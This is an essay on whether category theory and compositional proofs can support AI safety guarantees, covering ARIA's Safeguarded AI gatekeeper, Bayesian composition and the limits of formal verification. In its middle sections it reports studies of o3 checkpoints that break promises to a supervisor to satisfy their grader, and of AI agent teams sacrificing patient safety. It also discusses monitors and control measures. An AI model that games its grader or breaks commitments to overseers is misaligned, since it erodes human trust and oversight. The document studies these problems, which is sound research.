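In May 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant worked, and the Topos Institute, a centre for category theory, held three weeks of online talks to bring their communities together. David Spivak, Andrew Critch and Garrabrant organised the summit. *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, by the event's recorder, Hirsh, does not list Hedges among the lecturers.

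Hirsh noticed that when a safety researcher posed a problem in the conversations, a category theorist would often reply by questioning the concept behind it. When safety researchers wanted to control AI, for example, category theorists asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh, also a category theorist, sympathised with the questioners but mostly did not hear them then offer tools. Hirsh suggested a follow-up summit to test whether any of the abstractions were useful for AI safety.

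Some researchers have since used both sets of ideas. In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (2026), a discussion opened by the user Moby-Dick, Jonty Male writes that agent foundations increasingly borrows from applied category theory. Male's example is *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* by Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include Capucci. The internal model principle, from control theory, holds that under certain conditions a controller that cancels out disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them.

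Baltieri and colleagues give a precise meaning to "model". For systems that run without outside input, M models X if there is a map μ from the states of X onto all the states of M such that

μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x).

Suppose X cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, while M alternates between "even" and "odd". Sending each number to its parity works, because advancing and then taking the parity gives the same result as taking the parity and then switching. Grouping the numbers as {0, 1} and {2, 3} fails, because 0 moves to 1, which is in the same group, but 1 moves to 2, which is in the other. No rule for M could then determine the next group from the current one.

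Baltieri and colleagues prove that whenever one such system models another, one can also interpret the first as a Bayesian reasoner, though a crude one whose beliefs track the hidden state but never respond to observations. The internal model principle is that a controller which keeps the world in its target states contains a model. For Hedges's purposes, a safety proof would have to establish the converse, that a system containing the model will keep the world in those states.

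### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Its first director, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, had discussed category theory's role in AI safety in a video for the 2021 summit. The original plan, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, was to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only after someone has proved it safe. This requires:

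- a world-model, which describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world behaves, such as a power grid
- a specification, which defines safety within that model; in Dalrymple's example, the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000
- a proof certificate, which gives evidence that the AI meets the specification, in a form that a small, trusted program can check

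Frontier AI would help experts write the world-model and the specification, which humans would then audit. It would also train a controller to be easy to verify, and search for the proof. Nobody would have to trust the AI that searched for it, because the checker would reject a bad proof.

The proof must hold across a family of plausible conditions, which partly protects against a wrong world-model. Suppose the earlier rule forbids actions with more than a 5% risk, and an action's true risk is 30%. If the family includes conditions under which the risk is 30%, no valid proof exists and the gatekeeper blocks the action. If the highest risk in the family is 4%, the proof succeeds even though the action is dangerous.

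Hedges and Dalrymple both want mathematical guarantees about what happens in the world. Hedges wants an architecture that guarantees the system's preferences whatever the network learns, whereas Dalrymple would train a particular network and then prove something about it. Dalrymple also keeps the world-model outside the network, where people can inspect it, so the network gains nothing from a distorted internal estimate of risk.

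Hedges describes ARIA's approach as imposing a world-model engineered by humans, which somewhat overstates the difference. Dalrymple agrees that people cannot write down the world's complexity by hand, and wants AI assistants to help build the models in a common mathematical language. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether humans must be able to read and audit those models. That requirement seems reasonable for a power grid, but it is much harder to meet for a general-purpose assistant, whose actions could affect almost anything.

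#### Hedges's connection to the programme

The evidence linking Hedges to Safeguarded AI is thin. It consists of Baez listing Hedges among the people at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, and in a draft of the same post Baez admitted to not knowing enough about what the lab was doing. ARIA's entry for the lab's project lists four researchers, Jade Master, Zans Mihejevs, André Videla and Dylan Braithwaite, but not Hedges. ARIA's list of theory projects now marks this one as closed and names only its two leads, Master and Mihejevs.

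#### How the programme changed

ARIA has since narrowed the programme considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explains that it abandoned the search for a team to develop specialised machine learning because frontier models had improved faster than expected, and many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, published the same month, Baez reports that only a few of the theory teams were still part of the main project. Work would continue on software for programming with category theory, a general theory of how systems combine, and some example applications. David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind, Capucci and others were due to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole framework by September 2026.

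ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical systems controlled by software and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, in May 2026. Under this thesis, the programme moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools for modelling and verification. It also gives up on timely international agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, and aims instead to make society more resilient. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

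The programme still uses category theory after these changes. Ammann is betting that circuits, programs and many scientific models are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one mathematical language could describe them and how they combine. But the programme has moved away from what Hedges wanted to guarantee. It began as a plan to prove AI systems safe, and now mainly uses AI to prove other things correct. Verified AI controllers remain a possible application, but Ammann lists whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030" as an open question. An architecture with invariant preferences, if anyone could build one, would help to answer it.

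### Training, testing and monitoring

Most safety work tries to make existing models behave well by training, testing and monitoring them. Dalrymple is sceptical of this approach because a test covers a finite set of prompts and users can always try others. Dalrymple also thinks the current techniques cannot ensure safety even in combination. Hedges contrasts static guarantees with these methods in the CyberCat Institute's post on invariant preferences, but says the two complement each other in practice.

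*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) investigated whether models do what their developers intend or what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act identically, so we can't tell them apart by their good behaviour, and training can't penalise the wrong one. The guarantees would have to add a way to distinguish them.

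Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training instead of putting these claims in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

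They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 from before any safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
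| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise differ between the two beliefs by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. The factor would be 1 for a model that kept its promises regardless of what anyone wanted, and below 1 for a model that followed OpenAI's leadership. In 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the late checkpoints also followed the grader's preferences more than the early ones did.

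To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. But these results come mainly from coding, and from checkpoints that never had the safety training a released model gets. They show that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking, but are weaker evidence of how common it is in the models people use.

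Monitoring would catch some of this, since the o3 checkpoints sometimes discussed the grader openly in their reasoning. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, they discussed the grader openly in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published by the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

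#### What an architecture would have to rule out

To exclude reward-seeking by design, an architecture would have to make a model's choices independent of what it believes the grader rewards. Suppose b and b′ are two such beliefs, and everything else about a situation s is the same, including what the developers want. If π gives the model's choice, the condition is

π(s, b) = π(s, b′).

This looks like the symmetry of the two-pixel layer, except that there the designer knew which inputs to swap and could tie the weights together in advance. A belief about the grader has no fixed place in a network, and Højmark and colleagues changed it by altering the weights, so the guarantee would have to hold wherever the belief ended up.

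The condition is also too strict. A grader's rewards are often good evidence of what people want. A model that learns that graders reward well-tested code can reasonably conclude that its users want well-tested code, and should then write it. In early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it adopted a coding style that it believed EU law favored. A designer would want the model to treat the grader as evidence of what people want but never as a goal in itself, and that requirement is much harder to write as an equation about weights.

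Even Hedges's definition of a preference, which rests on the actions an agent selects, would need some care. While the grader and the developers agree, a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model select the same actions, so an observer would credit them with the same preferences. They would act differently if the grader and the developers disagreed. Open games are a natural way to describe this difference because they specify a player's responses in every context. The experiment on o3 in effect samples two contexts, although it changes the model's beliefs about payoffs rather than the payoffs. Two contexts were enough to show that the late checkpoint fails the condition, but no number of samples could prove that another model would meet it in every context.

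## Can these formalisms scale to real AI systems?

Testing can never cover every context, so a guarantee that holds in every context has to come from a proof. A large AI system is too big to reason about as a whole, so someone would have to build that proof from proofs about its parts. This works only if combining safe parts produces a safe system, the rules for combining parts still hold once the parts learn, small errors stay small, and the proof describes the world in which the system acts.

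### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

The hope that compositional methods can scale to real AI systems dates back to at least 2016, when *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggested building AI systems so that "guarantees about individual components can be combined according to their connections".

The CyberCat Institute has published one attempt at this. In *How to stay locally safe in a global world* (2023), Jade Master, who co-led the Glasgow project that ARIA funded, asks when a machine stays safe even though other machines can interfere with it. A machine here has a set of states, and its current state and an input determine which states could come next. Some of the states, P, are safe, and the machine starts in a set I within P. If ■(A) is the set of all states that can follow from a state in A, the test is

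μ(■(–) ∪ I) ⊆ P.

Computing the left side means starting with I, adding every state that can follow, and repeating until nothing new appears. The machine is safe if the result stays within P.

For example, suppose a pump can be idle, running or overheated, and the set of safe states, P, contains only the first two. On its own, the pump alternates between idle and running, so it stays in P. But if it is connected to a controller, and a running pump can switch the controller to "boost", which can overheat the pump, then the route from pump to controller and back leads out of P. Master calls a machine "locally safe in a global context" if no such route exists, and proposes a theorem that would reduce the question to facts about the individual connections. In the version on the Institute's blog (2024), Master describes the proof as "half-completed". The condition also covers every route through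 the network, and a network with a loop has infinitely many. The post gives no algorithm for checking them.

Master's model also follows only one machine's state at a time. Ten machines with ten states each give 100 states to check, instead of the ten billion possible combinations. The check therefore takes little computation, but it misses any danger that requires two machines to be in particular states at the same time. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach it alone, and that a graph of pairwise connections can't represent the problem. For example, one agent might be able to read customers' records but not send anything out, while another can email outsiders but has no records. They could leak the records only by working together.

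Hedges usually responds to emergence by describing each part in terms of what it does in every context, which helps here. The property "the first agent passes records only to agents that can't email outsiders" composes because a designer can check it at each connection, whereas "the first agent is safe" does not compose. But someone has to think of the checkable condition in advance.

#### Teams of AI agents

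AI agents that are safe alone can do worse in teams, even without an explicit conflict between them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

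Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's behaviour alone nor its team's behaviour on another task reliably predicted how the team would behave.

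Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix this when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of that difference, but much less of the gap on the recommender.

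Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the single-agent range on sepsis. It also nearly closed the gap on the recommender, except for Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on teams running Opus 4.1.

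These remedies only partly fit the mathematics. A shared specification resembles the condition that each part must meet. The safety lead supplies missing feedback, since no coder in the original team was responsible for what happened to the patients. But the lead does this by inspecting the whole system, which a compositional method is supposed to make unnecessary.

#### Agents that can run code

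A more general obstacle applies to agents that can write and run programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. The proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program will finish. This is the halting problem, which Turing showed no algorithm can solve in general. If the agent has limited memory and time, the question can be answered, but no known method does so efficiently in general.

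A list of approved tools doesn't stop an agent from running a dangerous program if the list includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data. A network whose architecture rules out a forbidden action would have the same weakness if one of its remaining actions were "run this code".

A designer only needs a method that certifies some useful agents and rejects the rest. Franco and Gershenson prove that any certification method that never approves an unsafe agent must also fail to approve some safe ones, which makes the method less useful but no less safe. Hedges wants to choose the architecture so that the proof is easy, which avoids having to judge every possible agent. It is unclear how much usefulness designers would have to give up, since current agents are useful in large part because they can run arbitrary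 code.

### Composition when the parts learn

The mathematics of belief has a composition rule much like the one for lenses. Suppose a process φ turns a hidden cause x into a signal y, with some randomness, and a second process ψ turns y into an observation z. A prior π gives the probability of each x before anyone observes anything. The Bayesian inverse φ†_π takes an observed y and returns the updated probabilities for x. The chain rule is

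(φ ; ψ)†_π = ψ†_{π;φ} ; φ†_π

where the semicolon means "followed by" and π;φ is the distribution of y before the observation. To work out x from z, first infer y from z, and then x from y.

For example, let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first channel copies x to y correctly 90% of the time, the second copies y to z correctly 80% of the time, and we observe that z is 1. In the direct calculation, z matches x if both channels are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Both values of x were equally likely, so the probability that x is 1 is also 0.74. Working part by part, we first find that y is 1 with probability 0.8. If y is 1 then x is 1 with probability 0.9, and if y is 0 then x is 1 with probability 0.1. This gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 again.

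According to a post Hedges wrote for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges conjectured this rule in 2019 in conversation with the mathematician Toby Smithe, who proved it a few months later. Hedges thinks a few people already knew it. *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021) contains a proof. Exact inference usually takes too much computation, so a neural network would approximate each inverse. If the forward processes φ and ψ are fixed, training the inverse of ψ first and then the inverse of φ gives the right answer. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that training both at once also works.

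They expect this to fail if φ and ψ are learning too, which is part of what "active inference" means. Each part would then have to learn an answer that changes as the other part learns, because the correct inverse of the second process depends on the first, as the subscript π;φ in the chain rule shows. Suppose x is 1 with probability 0.9 and z comes out as 0. If the first channel is 90% accurate, the probability that y was 1 is 0.53. If learning changes that channel's accuracy to 60%, the correct probability falls to 0.26, although the second channel hasn't changed.

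This conjecture still appears to be open. Smithe's thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), left the convergence of such algorithms to future work. The closest thing to an answer is in Smithe and Perin's *AutoBayes* (2025), which proves a chain rule for free energy, a standard measure of how bad an approximate inference is. Under this rule, the loss of the whole is an appropriate sum of the losses of its parts. But the slopes of the local losses do not generally combine into the slope of the whole, because changing one part can also change another part's loss. Smithe and Perin think software could correct for this. Their result supports the suspicion about where things go wrong, but it doesn't establish whether learning converges.

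Another problem, which doesn't involve learning, is that inference on parts placed side by side loses information when the parts are correlated, as Smithe and Perin note. Suppose two fair coins always land the same way, and a separate sensor with 90% accuracy reports heads for each. The probability that both are heads is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 98.8%. Inferring each coin separately gives only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and leaves an 18% chance that the coins differ, which is impossible. This is a simple example of the CyberCat Institute's worry about decisions that only look independent.

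#### What emergence would cost

Hedges finds some hope in the negative conjecture. If the learning system does not behave like the sum of its parts, perhaps this emergence is where intelligence and creativity come from, since Hedges doesn't see many other possible sources. Hedges adds that nothing is yet known about how such systems behave.

If the hope is right, people would build these systems for abilities that nobody could derive from separate descriptions of the parts. A safety proof assembled from those descriptions would then miss the behaviour that matters most. This would also undermine invariant preferences, which are only as safe as the system's beliefs are accurate.

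Some guarantees would hold even if learning doesn't converge. The two-weight layer keeps its symmetry whatever it learns, and an architecture that permanently blocks an action will likewise keep blocking it. But guarantees like these cover the form of a network's outputs, and a guarantee about what happens in the world would still depend on the system having true beliefs.

### Small errors in many parts

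Suppose a system has 100 parts, each safe with probability 0.99. If they fail independently, the probability that all of them are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. If we don't know how the failures are related, we can't rely on that figure. The union bound still holds, so the chance that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the individual chances. Here that sum is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. For the bound to guarantee 99% safety for the whole system, each part could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing.

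One response is to catch failures before they do damage. If a monitor catches 90% of each part's failures, the chance of an uncaught failure is 0.001 per part, and by the union bound the whole system is at least 90% likely to be safe. The parts don't have to fail independently for this to hold, but the monitor does have to catch 90% of each part's failures in practice.

Errors in strategy behave somewhat differently. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, extends open games to players who are only approximately optimal. A strategy is within ε of optimal if it is exactly optimal for some set of payoffs that differ from the true ones by at most ε. Ghani proves that for players who move simultaneously and have finitely many moves, approximating the whole game is the same as approximating each part. If a hundred players are each within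 ε, the whole game is within ε too, not 100ε. (This is partly because Ghani measures error by the largest difference for any player, instead of adding the differences up.)

The result for games played in sequence is weaker. Ghani proves that an approximate equilibrium of the whole is made up of approximate equilibria of the parts. A safety argument needs the opposite direction, from the parts to the whole. Ghani thinks this is probably impossible to prove with the same ε, and says that the error grows by a bounded amount, but does not give the proof.

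Ghani's results also require that feedback never magnifies differences as it travels backwards. The lens that squares a number and then triples it breaks this rule, because with an input of 2 it multiplies feedback by 12, turning an error of 0.1 into 1.2. In reinforcement learning, a discount of 0.9 shrinks errors at every step. If every reward is wrong by at most 0.01, the total error is at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the process runs. So a long chain of parts need not be a problem if each part shrinks the errors it receives, and designers can check each part separately.

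Even then, a small error in payoffs can allow a large difference in behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for defecting is always 1 higher than the payoff for cooperating. Raising the payoff for cooperating by 0.5 and lowering the payoff for defecting by 0.5 makes them equal, so with ε = 0.5 every combination of moves is an approximate equilibrium, including mutual cooperation. Ghani says that the theory measures closeness in payoffs, not in actions. A safety proof that relies on what the players do would need something stronger.

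### The model and the specification

A proof about an AI system's effects applies only to the model of the world and the definition of safety it assumes. Critics of formal verification consider this the main weakness of the approach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world-model, a specification and a verifier don't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, getting accurate enough data would be very hard.

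The proponents concede much of this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple co-wrote, describes accurate world-models, precise specifications and verification at scale as "all difficult problems". Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be a "sound overapproximation" rather than exact, allowing for everything that could really happen and some things that couldn't. For example, a model might give only an upper limit for a temperature, such as 50 degrees. If that limit is correct, a proof based on it holds whatever the exact temperature is.

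This caution means rejecting some useful things along with the dangerous ones. Ammann suggests one could guarantee that a virus won't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells too.

Ammann also proposes limiting how much each proof has to cover. An advanced AI controller could work alongside a simpler, trusted backup, and the proof would show only that the backup could still recover control over the next couple of steps. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup if they diverged. One commenter on Ammann's post objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems too strong, because the monitor is there for cases where the model is wrong, which the proof doesn't cover. The system's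 safety therefore depends partly on the monitor noticing those cases in time.

Ammann says the approach suits power grids and supply chains, where the science is good enough to build models, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally. This is a serious limit for Hedges's proposal, which counts ChatGPT as an agent whose preferences an architecture should control.

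#### Verifying the network itself

Another option is to prove properties of a trained network directly. One method takes a range of inputs and calculates a range that must contain every possible output, but the ranges tend to become too wide as they pass through the layers. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms as separate ranges gives −1 to 1. An exact method can check each combination of on and off neurons separately, but 50 neurons that could be either already give about a million billion combinations.

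In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, points to successful work of this kind on simpler networks but agrees that it probably isn't practical for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Omohundro therefore prefers gatekeepers, which check a proof about each proposed action instead of verifying the network. Hedges's idea would also avoid the difficulty, but nobody has yet found a suitable architecture.

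#### AI-written proofs

Formal verification has also required an enormous amount of human work. Researchers have fully verified an operating-system kernel, seL4, but the labour involved has limited the method's spread. Ammann expects AI to change this. In early 2025, Ammann reported that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematical problems for automated provers, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. The models had trained on feedback from proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof.

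Progress like this makes a gatekeeper more plausible, because its checker can accept a proof too long for anyone to read. Proofs about complicated software, or about how hundreds of parts fit together, may soon take little effort to produce. AI might also settle the conjecture by Hedges and Smithe, once someone states it precisely enough.

But people still have to make sure the proof is about the right thing. This is fairly easy for a mathematical conjecture because the statement is usually short and mathematicians agree on what it means. A statement that an AI system will operate a power grid safely has to include a description of the grid and a definition of harm. Ink & Switch, a research lab that keeps a public notebook on its work for Safeguarded AI, writes that formal guarantees create "a modelling problem" before they create an AI problem.
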